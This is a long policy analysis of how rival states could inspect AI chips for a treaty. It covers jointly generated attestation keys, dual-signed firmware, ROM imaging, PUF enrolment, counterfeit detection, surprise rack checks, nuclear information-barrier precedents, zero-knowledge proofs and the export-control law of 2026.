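|---|---|---|
| Key creation | Keep a copy, or create keys it can predict | The chip creates its own key, with random numbers from both states |
| Certificate | Certify a key that is not in an approved chip | Both states sign every certificate |
| First firmware | Supply code that reports false measurements | Image the ROM on sampled chips |
| Later firmware | Approve a version that weakens the feature | Require both states' signatures |
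| Revocation | Keep a compromised key valid | Maintain a joint list |
| Reference values | Present altered firmware as the approved version | Produce the values together |

Inspectors would need much better documentation than Nvidia gives the public. The researchers could not determine which of two processors in the H100 produces the signed report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They thought this didn't matter for security, since Nvidia's customers have to trust both processors. But an inspector would have to review whichever one holds the key.

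### Creating a key that nobody can copy

A factory can create a key on a separate computer and load it into the chip, or the chip can create the key itself. The IETF document describes a circular problem with loading keys from outside. The factory has to protect each key on its way to the chip, which requires other keys that somebody must already have delivered safely. If the factory is untrusted, it is clearly better for the chip to create the key.

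*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design that does this. A small security chip sits beside Graphcore's AI processor. The first time it starts, it generates a random secret *u* and stores it where later firmware can't read it. Graphcore itself never sees *u*. At each start-up, the security chip derives its attestation key from the secret and the firmware. In simplified form,

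*k* = *F*(*u*, *h*)

where *h* is the hash of the firmware and *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards to find *u*. Changing the firmware changes *h* and therefore *k*, so altered firmware cannot sign with the approved version's key.

This protection has a gap, however, because the second stage of firmware also has access to a long-term identity key that stays the same when the firmware changes. A malicious second stage could use that key to certify an attestation key for a firmware version that isn't running. Graphcore's main defence is that the malicious firmware would need Graphcore's signature, which doesn't help if the chip's maker is the suspect. A treaty version should create the identity keys in the unchangeable first stage, as the paper also suggests, although this would make that code more complicated.

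The random number generator needs attention too. A dishonest designer could build one whose output looks random but which the designer can predict, as critics suspected of Dual_EC_DRBG. The two states could guard against this by each supplying a number of their own:

*u* = *H*(*c*, *a*, *b*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *c* is the chip's random number, *a* comes from the inspected state and *b* from the inspecting state. Even if the inspected state can predict *c*, it can't calculate *u* without *b*. The inspecting state can't calculate *u* either, because it lacks *a* and *c*. Each side would plug its own device into the test equipment to deliver its number, and the equipment must not record the numbers. The design review would have to confirm that the chip mixes all three numbers and can't reveal the result.

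The matching public key does not have to be secret, but the IETF document warns that it needs an unbroken chain of custody. Otherwise an attacker could get the parties to certify a key that the attacker controls. If Huawei sent the inspectors a file of public keys, some could belong to a server instead of a chip. Staff from both states should therefore read each public key directly from the chip and have the chip sign a fresh random number. The chip should be in a shielded box while they do this, so that no outside computer can answer for it. Both states would then sign the certificate.

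This need not slow production much. At ten seconds a chip, the earlier example's monthly output of 100,800 finished chips would take 280 hours, which one test station could manage. At a minute a chip, it would take 1,680 hours, which would require three stations working around the clock.

Chips already in data centres are harder to fix. If Huawei loaded their keys, inspectors have to assume copies exist. Some chips may have unused fuses that could store a new secret. For the rest, new firmware could create a new key in ordinary storage, but anyone with the old keys might still be able to imitate or reprogram these chips.

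### Giving both states control of the firmware

A chip's maker normally approves its firmware. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to move this authority to the inspecting state by revoking the maker's key. But the inspected state would be unlikely to let a rival alone decide what runs on its chips. Requiring valid signatures from both states before a chip starts new firmware seems more acceptable. The chip would need to store both states' public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite.

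Revocation also has to cover old firmware. Suppose a version that Huawei signed before the agreement has a flaw that lets the operator switch off the usage counter. If the chip still accepts signatures from Huawei's old key, the operator can reinstall that version. The chip can prevent this by burning a fuse that permanently disables the old key. It also needs a minimum version number that can only go up, so that the operator can't reinstall firmware that both states signed if someone later finds a flaw in it.

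Requiring two signatures gives each state a veto over the other's updates, including urgent repairs. The veto becomes much more powerful if chips need regular updates to keep working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the security processor in their scheme could block a chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. A state could then shut down its rival's data centres within that time by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of an update when the parties disagree, and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The states should probably let chips keep running the last version they both approved, unless an agreed procedure has found a violation.

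### Checking the first code and the reference values

In Birkholz and colleagues' example, the ROM measures the bootloader, a small program that starts the rest of the software, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. No earlier code measures the ROM, so the endorser has to vouch for it. Malicious code in the ROM can report the approved hash for whatever it loads next.

Inspectors have to image the ROM itself, because a rigged chip could output the approved code instead of the ROM's real contents. Baker and colleagues would image only the first-stage code. In one common type of ROM, the factory stores each bit as the presence or absence of a via. A laboratory can photograph the vias and read off the bits. A 64-kilobyte ROM holds 524,288 bits, which a computer can compare with the approved code almost instantly. A mask sets the pattern of vias, so every chip the factory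 prints with that mask contains the same code.

The method works much less well on fuses or flash memory. Flash stores data as electric charge, which an ordinary SEM image doesn't show, and the contents can differ from one chip to the next. Graphcore's design keeps its first-stage code in a region of flash that the maker can write only once. An agreement could require a ROM whose bits are visible in images.

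The two states also need to produce their own reference values. If reviewers can see the source code, each state can compile it on its own computers and check that the resulting files match. The build process has to be exactly repeatable, since even a different date stamp would change the hash. If the code is secret, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides jointly emulate a compliant start-up on a system that protects confidential information. Comparing a chip's hash with the one from the emulation can show that both ran the same firmware, but somebody still has to check that the firmware works as intended.

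### Keeping the approved firmware in place

The random number in an attestation proves that the chip signed the report recently, but not that it measured its firmware recently. The IETF document notes that a device may have collected the values long before it signed them. An operator might start a chip with approved firmware, pass the check, and then load something else.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to detect or prevent this:

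- A firmware update could remove the option to disable secure boot. Other companies have tried this, and attackers have found ways around it.
- A hardware counter could go up at every clock tick that the chip runs without approved firmware. Nobody could turn it back, and it would need to be large enough not to overflow.
- Inspectors could query the chip at random times and require a very quick answer.
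- Electricity meters could confirm that the chip has stayed on since its last check.

The hardware counter looks like the strongest of these because inspectors can read it months later, but it has to be built into the chip from the start. Random queries could be introduced sooner. If a chip runs forbidden firmware 1% of the time, 299 queries at random moments have a 95% chance of catching it, as long as the chip can't switch back to permitted firmware before the answer is due. But the queries need a network connection, which may conflict with a data centre's security rules.

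### Identity from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by random differences in its transistors. No factory can reproduce these differences exactly, whereas a stored key can be copied. The most common kind of PUF relies on SRAM, the fast memory built into most processors. Each SRAM cell has two halves that are meant to match. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger half determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. Most cells start the same way every time, but the overall pattern differs from chip to chip.

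Two readings of the pattern from the same chip typically differ in about 3% to 6% of their bits at room temperature, and in perhaps 10% to 15% if the chip is very hot, cold or old. Readings from two different chips differ in about half their bits.

Suppose inspectors compare 256 bits and accept up to 64 differences. At a 5% bit error rate, the right chip would show about 13 differences, while a different chip would show about 128. Even at a 15% bit error rate, the test would wrongly reject the right chip only about once in 100,000 readings. It would accept a randomly chosen wrong chip less than once in a thousand trillion readings. These figures assume that the bits are independent and evenly split between 0s and 1s. Real memory doesn't quite meet those assumptions, so the test would make mistakes more often in practice.

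Making a secret key from the pattern is harder because every bit has to be right. At a 5% error rate, a 128-bit reading would be entirely correct only about once in 700 attempts. With a simple fix, using 15 cells for each bit of the key and taking a majority vote, the key would fail about once in 43,000 readings. At a 15% error rate it would still fail about once in 13 readings, so practical designs use stronger error correction.

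A physical unclonable function (PUF) shows that a chip is the same one that somebody enrolled earlier by recording its first response. The value of that result depends on who was present at enrolment and what else they checked. If the maker alone does the enrolment, the result doesn't prove much. Huawei, for example, could enrol an altered chip as easily as a sound one. A maker with a complete list of responses might also be able to program another device to imitate the chip. And the supposed PUF could be ordinary memory filled with numbers that the maker chose, which only a design review and imaging would expose.

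The two states should therefore jointly enrol each chip when it creates its key, and can then draw the sample for destruction from the enrolled chips. If the sample is sound, a matching PUF response from a chip in a data centre two years later links that chip to the group the inspectors sampled.

Many existing chips may have no PUF that inspectors can use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a possible substitute, which identifies individual GPUs by small differences in memory timing and needs no special hardware or key from the maker. Inspectors could record these fingerprints from chips already in service. They would have to control the computer running the test, since an operator could otherwise falsify the timings. Someone would also need to test how stable the fingerprints are on Ascend chips after years of heavy use.

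The June 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also published as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, describes PUFs as a helpful layer of defence, but one that is unlikely, even with other anti-tamper measures, to give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the hardware. That seems prudent, because a PUF is good at exposing a swapped chip but may not react to a change elsewhere on the same chip.

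### Four kinds of counterfeit

A counterfeit is usually a part that a dishonest seller passes off as another company's product. Under a treaty, the real maker might be the counterfeiter, so inspectors need to establish whether the chip is the one the inspected state declared.

| Counterfeit | Why a state might use it | How inspectors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without the feature, in a compliant package | To run forbidden work on a chip that seems to be under control | Feature tests, X-rays of the package, imaging of a sample |
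| Clone of an approved chip | To install an altered imitation, perhaps with a copied key | Jointly recorded PUF responses, imaging of a sample |
| Relabelled older part | To pass off a chip made before the feature existed as a new one | Photographs of the die, feature and speed tests |
| Chip from an undeclared run | To add computing power that nobody has counted | The register and the count of wafers and dies |

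A state could also sell a fast new chip under an old name so that inspectors underestimate its speed. A timed calculation might expose this, unless the firmware slows the chip down.

A chip from an undeclared production run may be identical to an approved one and pass every laboratory test. It is a counterfeit only because it isn't in the records. If inspectors find one in a declared data centre, its lack of a certificate should expose it. If it is in a secret data centre, they can detect it only by noticing that wafers, dies or memory are missing from the factory's accounts.

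### Which standard tests still work

SAE International, an American standards organisation, first published AS6171 in 2016 as a set of test methods for suspect electronic parts. Laboratories choose tests based on how dangerous a counterfeit would be and which kinds of counterfeit they expect. They usually start with methods that leave the part intact, then move on to more expensive or destructive ones.

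The standard was a response to problems such as old chips that sellers had pulled from scrapped circuit boards, sanded down and printed with new markings. In those cases, comparing the part with the maker's data sheet or a sample from the maker helps a lot. Inspectors who suspect the maker can't trust either reference, which makes some of the tests much less useful.

| Test | Usual purpose | Value when the maker is the suspect |
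|---|---|---|
| Documents and packaging | Find forged labels or an impossible date | Low, because the maker can issue real ones |
| Visual inspection and solvent tests | Find sanding, new coatings and altered markings | Low against the maker, better for tampering in a data centre |
| X-ray fluorescence | Identify the metals in the contacts and coating | Low, because the maker can use the usual materials |
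| X-ray imaging | Check the dies and connections inside | Good, if inspectors have the approved package drawing |
| Acoustic microscopy | Find cracks, gaps and signs of earlier heating | Moderate, mainly for packages that someone has reopened |
| Opening the package | Read the die's markings and examine its structure | Good for the structure, poor for the markings |
| Electrical tests | Check that the part meets its specification | Good, if inspectors write the tests |
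| Design recovery | Compare the circuits with a known design | High, if inspectors have reviewed that design |

The cheap tests at the top lose the most value, because they mainly check whether a part came from the company on the label. The Ascend inspectors may be quite sure that it did, so they could skip most of the paperwork and spend the money on X-rays, electrical tests and imaging. Visual inspection is still worth doing, since it takes minutes and could reveal that an operator has removed a chip's lid.

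### How a teardown identified TSMC's dies

Outside laboratories can already identify who made a die inside an Ascend chip. TechInsights examined the package and dies of the Ascend 910B in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced that it had completed its first analyses of the newer 910C (TechInsights, 2025). That work found that TSMC had made the dies, as Bloomberg reported in October.

A factory leaves many physical traces in a chip, such as the spacing of the wires and the materials in each layer, and relabeling the chip doesn't change them. Laboratories can compare these traces with those in chips known to come from a particular factory. A chip that matches on dozens of them is very unlikely to have been made elsewhere.

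TSMC's response supports the finding. Notebookcheck quotes the company as saying that the 910C contained the same die "analyzed by this organization in October 2024", not a more recently made one. TSMC added that it had since stopped making and selling those chips. Huawei had therefore used the older die in a product with a newer name, so inspectors should look inside a package before they accept the age its label implies.

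The case is strong evidence that a laboratory can identify a die's maker without the chip designer's cooperation. But a few samples can't show how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, and the date when production stopped comes from TSMC's own statement, not the teardown. The method would also be less decisive between two Chinese factories, because chips from Huawei's own plants could look almost the same as SMIC's if both use the same machines and recipes. Inspectors would want samples from each declared factory to learn how their chips differ.

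### A register of chips and surprise checks of the racks

Both states need a register to connect the laboratory results with the chips in use. It could list each chip's public key, PUF response, production batch, owner and current location. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of each.

Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover the existing stock quite easily, because a small number of companies own most of the chips and already keep records for export controls. This applies less well to Ascend chips, because Huawei has hundreds of supernode customers, most of them presumably in China and not covered by American export paperwork. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government might pressure companies to falsify their records.

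Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for following sensitive goods after a sale: Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But inspectors who visit only once are easy to deceive. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

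Inspectors therefore need to return without warning and take two kinds of sample. They can pick entries from the register and ask to see those chips, which tests whether the declared chips are still there. A data centre with 10,000 registered chips and 1,000 unregistered ones would pass this test every time, so inspectors also need to pick positions in the racks and check whether the chips they find there are on the register. Auditors check a warehouse against its stock list in both directions for the same reason.

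A surprise check of the racks could go like this:

1. Inspectors arrive at short notice, post people at the exits and photograph the racks.
2. The two states draw the rack positions at random, using the same method as for the laboratory samples.
3. The operator moves its work to other machines, clears any sensitive data and switches off the selected servers.
4. Inspectors remove the chips and connect each one to their own test board inside a shielded box.
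5. They check the signature, the PUF response and the version of the firmware, and X-ray the package.
6. They send a few of the chips to the laboratories and return the rest to the racks.

The shielded box prevents a compliant chip elsewhere in the building from responding in place of the one on the test board. The chips for the laboratories should come from a second random draw after the other tests.

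If 1% of the chips in the racks at DeepSeek's planned site were unregistered, checking 299 positions would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes per chip, five teams could finish in about 20 hours. The operator would mainly lose computing time, because several AI chips often share a board and removing one would interrupt the others.

Aarne and Petrie propose two further measures that would make the checks more informative. First, each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy an entire altered batch. With state-made chips, this would also make the sample from one data centre more representative of the others, at least until someone moved the chips. Second, the devices would log when they were on and off, and the operator would have to explain any gaps, because a chip that was off for two days might have had a faulty power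 supply, or someone might have removed and opened it.

An operator could also mix registered and unregistered chips in the same cluster. Baker and colleagues warn that a few chips without the agreed firmware could pass data around without logging it, while the compliant chips reported accurately. They suggest that each compliant chip should require a certificate from any other chip before working with it. This would make it harder to add undeclared chips to a declared cluster, though the operator could still link undeclared chips together in a separate cluster.

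## Inspecting without exposing either side's secrets

Design reviews, factory visits and laboratory teardowns all give a rival information that the inspected state would normally keep secret. Huawei and SMIC could refuse inspection for that reason alone, and so could Nvidia if Chinese inspectors asked to examine its chips.

### What inspectors could learn

The circuits of a chip already on sale are not much of a secret. Anyone with an Ascend chip can take it apart, as TechInsights has done, and a well-equipped laboratory could work out much of its design. But inspectors would also see what a teardown can't show, including the hardware description, the engineers' reasons for their choices and the designs of Huawei's unreleased chips. The unreleased designs are probably the most sensitive, because a competitor who saw them early could plan around them. If reviewers need a year, they would have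 to start on the 970 series well before its launch.

SMIC has more to lose from a factory inspection. Inspectors may need its settings for correcting masks, and they can't account for every die without learning the yield. American officials could use an accurate yield to judge how well export controls are holding SMIC back. If they knew which step the dies fail at, they might learn which machines or materials to restrict next.

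Inspectors might also find exploitable weaknesses. AI agents have already found previously unknown bugs in open security modules. A reviewer who found such a bug in Huawei's module could report it or secretly pass it to an intelligence agency. A flaw in the circuits would remain exploitable for years. An agreement could require reviewers to report every flaw, but nobody could prove that a reviewer had withheld one. Huawei's best protection would be to run the same AI tools on the design before handing it over.

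Even the register of chips is sensitive. A complete list of a country's AI data centres would help treaty inspectors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage or bomb those centres.

### The fear of a foreign off-switch

The inspected state would also worry about what a governance feature lets its rival do. If one state alone can sign the licences or recent updates that chips need to keep running, it has a kind of off-switch for the other state's chips.

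China has already raised this fear about American chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its performance to meet American export rules at the time. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the chip. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location functions in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It cited no test that had found a backdoor in an H20.

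The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the US government had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier.

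A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal security review would have been a much greater threat. China began such a review of Micron, an American memory maker, on March 31, 2023, and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some Chinese companies that run critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products.

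Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no off-switch and should never have one. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made users trust the technology less. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing off-switches, but it is right that a way to control chips remotely attracts attackers. Anyone who stole the signing key for expiring licences could switch off many chips. Requiring signatures from both states would make such a theft harder.

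The CAC can now also cite the US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The options include inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

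The H20 dispute was hard to settle because Nvidia could not prove with documents that the chip had no backdoor, and the two governments had no agreed way to examine it.

### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on a very similar problem since the late 1980s. If a state declares that a container holds a nuclear warhead due for dismantling, inspectors can check by measuring the radiation, but the measurements would also reveal how the warhead is built. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a system that processes the secret measurements and displays only a pass or a fail (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

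Both states have to trust this device. In certification, the inspected state checks that the device is safe and will not leak secrets. In authentication, the inspecting state checks that the result is true. According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), each is fairly easy on its own. Doing both is harder because whichever state examines the device last in private could alter it, so both want to go last.

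MacArthur and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The two states design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The inspected state builds or receives several identical units and certifies them all in private.
3. The inspecting state picks one unit at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Both states seal the rest as spares.
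4. The inspecting state examines the units it took home, using any test it likes.
5. The two states jointly test the unit chosen for the inspection.
6. They use that unit to make the measurement.

The inspecting state never examines the chosen unit in private, but the inspected state doesn't know in advance which unit that will be. Suppose there are *N* units, the inspected state has altered *k* of them, and the inspecting state takes *m* home. The cheat succeeds only if the chosen unit is altered and all those taken home are sound, which has a probability of

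(*k* / *N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The table gives the cheat's best option when there are ten units and the home laboratory recognises every alteration.

| Units taken home | Best number to alter | Chance that the cheat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% |

Taking more than five units home would not help, because if the state alters just one of the ten units, there is always a 10% chance that the inspectors choose it. Only a larger set of units would lower that chance.

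The procedure also requires the inspected state to guard the units from certification until the inspection, and the inspecting state to make sure that nobody alters or swaps them after it chooses. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood. They also assume that both states sincerely want the agreement to work, which is optimistic for a treaty meant to detect cheating.

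Random selection would suit the equipment that chip inspectors bring with them, such as test boards and X-ray machines. It is harder to apply to the AI chips, because they are under inspection and also serve as inspection equipment by producing signed reports. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz suggests classifying equipment by who last had sole control of it. Under that rule, even an Nvidia chip counts as Chinese equipment if it is in a Chinese data centre.

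### Thirty years of prototypes

No information barrier has yet satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser trace the attempts back to a system that Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing in the late 1980s. A later American system, built to support talks with Russia and the IAEA, used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. Its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and published their designs, but most of the other systems relied on complex or proprietary parts. Glaser (2018) likewise concluded in *Hardware Security at the Limit* that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system.

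The inspections that did take place used much simpler instruments. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed inspectors to use basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. If the inspecting state supplied the counters, it had to send them 30 days in advance. The inspected state could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them with an inspector present, and it stored them between visits.

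Inspectors authenticated a radiation counter mainly by checking that it responded to a known radioactive source. They did little or nothing to look for tampering in its software. A chip inspector who checked only that the usage counter goes up would be doing much the same.

Kütt and Glaser tried to make authentication easier by using old electronics. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe computer and its MOS 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The design is also unlikely to contain a backdoor meant to defeat the inspection device, because it predates the device.

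The device sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 groups and compares the number in each group with a reference measurement:

*χ*² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

Here *M* is the number counted in a group, *T* is the number in the reference, and the sum covers all 12 groups. A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The totals clearly separated the two. A measurement takes two to three minutes at a typical count rate.

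This is good evidence that a very simple computer can do the job. But the tests used weak laboratory sources instead of warheads, and somebody would still have to show that a particular 6502 is as old as claimed. Manufacturers still make the chip, so a state could supply a new one with something added. Kütt and Glaser planned to study whether X-rays could be used to check the circuits, or whether the age of the parts could be confirmed.

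Vavrek and colleagues accept modern electronics and look for signs of tampering. They use fuzz testing, which feeds a system random inputs to see how it responds. The inspecting state runs its radiation detector through a secret series of random settings and records the results. When it gets the detector back from the inspected state, it runs the same series again. Radiation varies randomly, so the results never match exactly, but tampering should make them differ by more than chance would explain.

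The team tested this on two kinds of tampering. One version of the software added 10% to the counts during a particular hour, and 38 of 100 repeated measurements raised an alarm. The other adjusted the counts whenever the total looked wrong, and 70 of 100 raised an alarm. Without tampering, the first trial produced no false alarms. The second appears to have produced one, even though the team had doubled the alarm threshold to allow for detector drift.

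Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used a caesium source, their test would miss tampering that takes effect only near weapons-grade material. They also expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, which output only a few bits.

For AI chips, the bigger limitation is that fuzz testing needs a trustworthy first measurement. Inspectors could use it on their own test boards after a visit. On an Ascend chip, it could show that something had changed since the two states enrolled the chip, but not that the chip was sound when they enrolled it.

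### Where AI chips differ from warheads

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so inspectors can't check one the way enthusiasts checked the 6502. They also can't use such a simple computer for the inspection. Kütt and Glaser's program takes up about 4,000 bytes, while images of one layer of a large AI die take up about 38 terabytes. Comparing those images with a layout requires modern computers, which both states would have to certify and authenticate.

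Nuclear inspectors also have a better source of reference objects than chip inspectors do. They can choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A chip chosen at random from a busy data centre might work perfectly and still contain a backdoor, so the inspected state's reliance on it is only weak evidence that it is a trustworthy reference.

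There are also far more chips than warheads. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, whereas Huawei may have shipped about 560,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. Two states could keep a dozen instruments under joint seal, but not every chip. However, chips are cheap enough that a state could let a rival take a few hundred apart in a foreign laboratory, which no state would allow with its warheads.

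Chip secrets are also worth money. A chip design can earn billions of dollars but loses much of its value within a few years as newer chips replace it, whereas a warhead design has no legal market and can remain dangerous for decades. A chip leak is therefore easier to compensate. The states could also agree to reveal some details only after a chip has been on sale for a while, though inspectors would have to work without them until then. Private companies own many of the secrets, so a government might have to compel or pay them to cooperate.

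### Ways to reveal less

The table compares five ways to limit what the inspecting state learns.

| Method | What the inspecting state learns | Main weakness | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only the security module and its connections | How the module works and what it controls | A bypass elsewhere on the chip | Open-source modules exist, but rival states have not inspected each other's chips this way |
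| Guarded review room | Everything its reviewers can remember | The inspected state may control the computers | Yes, for software and network equipment |
| Software that reports only match or mismatch | A result, and perhaps images of disputed places | Both states must trust the computer | Only in prototypes for warheads |
| Third-party laboratory | The laboratory's findings | Both states must trust the laboratory | Yes, for chemical weapons and some commercial chips |
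| Zero-knowledge proof | That the design obeys particular rules | Rules that nobody thought to include | Only for small circuits and in tests related to warheads |

The simplest option is for the inspected state to disclose only the module and its connections, which reveals few secrets if the module is already open source. The state would still have to show that no other route reaches the computing arrays.

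Reviewers read the design in a guarded room, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their phones and notes behind. The closest precedent comes from Huawei itself, which in 2010 opened a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearance examined its network equipment and source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. It kept the centre open for years, which suggests that it could tolerate this degree of disclosure.

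In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance. British officials did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The centre's staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Chip reviewers would likewise have to confirm that the files they read match the chips in use.

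A computer could compare the files without showing them to the inspecting state. Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons, which check that two files are identical, from functional comparisons, which check that two versions of a design do the same things. Exact comparisons leave very little doubt but require a copy that both sides already trust. Brotz would start with agreed requirements and compare each stage with the one before it, from the circuit diagram to the netlist and the layout. At each stage, the computer must confirm that the design does what both sides agreed and nothing more.

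Many tools for functional comparison are still research projects. Brotz suggests testing them on both sound and deliberately altered designs, with one organisation preparing blind tests for another. The United States and China could do this now with open-source designs, since neither would have to reveal any secrets.

Comparison software would still reveal a little of the design, because someone has to look at each mismatch it reports to rule out dust. In the public test at 28 nm, images of only the falsely flagged cells would have shown about 0.025% of the cells checked, which seems acceptable. But the inspecting state should not be able to submit its own guesses at the layout, because enough answers of "match" or "mismatch" would let it reconstruct the design. The inspected state can prevent this by publishing a hash of its layout file in advance and allowing comparisons only with that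 file.

The two states could use MacArthur and colleagues' method to choose the computer. They might buy 20 identical machines from ordinary shops, pick one at random for the comparison and let each side take apart some of the others. They would destroy the chosen machine's storage afterwards.

A third-party laboratory could see everything and report only its findings. Makers of smart cards already show their chip designs to independent laboratories in confidence, but they do so voluntarily, to get a certificate. A treaty laboratory would hold the secrets of two rival states, which would make it an attractive target for spies. A neutral laboratory would also be hard to find, since many of the most capable ones are in the United States or allied countries.

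### Proving a rule without showing the design

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser describes applying this idea to warheads, using physical detectors instead of electronics in the critical parts of the measurement.

In a version that Glaser and two colleagues published in 2014, neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a set of detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would add *t* counts to a particular detector. The inspected state secretly loads that detector with *N* − *t* counts beforehand. After the measurement, the detector shows

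(*N* − *t*) + *t* = *N*

If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about *N*, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If it is a fake, some detectors show a different number.

The inspected state could load the detectors so that a fake would pass. It therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead from a deployed missile. A cheat has at most a 50% chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing ten in a row is less than one in a thousand. In 2016 researchers tested a version of the method on arrangements of metal cubes, though not on warheads.

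A zero-knowledge proof about a chip would use mathematics instead of neutrons. The inspected state would publish a hash of its netlist and then prove, without revealing the netlist, that it obeys an agreed rule, such as "every finished operation reaches the usage counter". Researchers have produced such proofs for small circuits. They may become practical for a security module, but seem far off for an entire AI chip.

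A zero-knowledge proof would also hide anything the stated rules don't cover. A human reviewer might notice that a counter can overflow even if no rule mentions it, but the proof would confirm only that the hidden file meets the rules. Inspectors would still have to compare that file with real chips.

The most sensible approach is probably to publish the module openly, examine its connections in a review room, and check the rest of the chip with comparison software. Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace some of the work in the review room.

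### What the law allows in late 2026

American law makes it hard to work with the companies inspectors would need to visit. The United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Anyone who sends them technology covered by American export rules generally needs a licence. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. An American inspector who explained to SMIC why a chip layer kept failing might break that rule.

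A design review raises the same problem, because telling Huawei how to fix a security flaw could count as transferring technology. Published information is exempt, which is another advantage of an open-source module. American companies are also allowed to share some technology with listed companies while developing international standards, so the two countries might be able to design a module through a standards body.

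Taking a chip apart seems legally easier. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate its rules, but said it did not intend to act against anyone who obtained one solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing.

On October 16, 2026, China published its own draft restrictions, which would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would restrict the design technology for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A 2.5-dimensional chip has dies side by side on an interposer, as the Ascend 950 appears to, and a 3-dimensional chip has stacked dies. Huawei might therefore need a licence to show its package designs to American reviewers.

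The draft would not ban such exports outright, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The public could comment until November 15, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said the duty to register exports would apply immediately, including to exports already under way.

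Each government wrote its own restrictions and could exempt inspectors from them, so the political obstacles may be greater than the legal ones. On November 30, PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported that a scandal surrounding Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was stirring debate over whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips from China. That makes this a poor time to propose that American engineers help check Huawei's designs and point out the mistakes.

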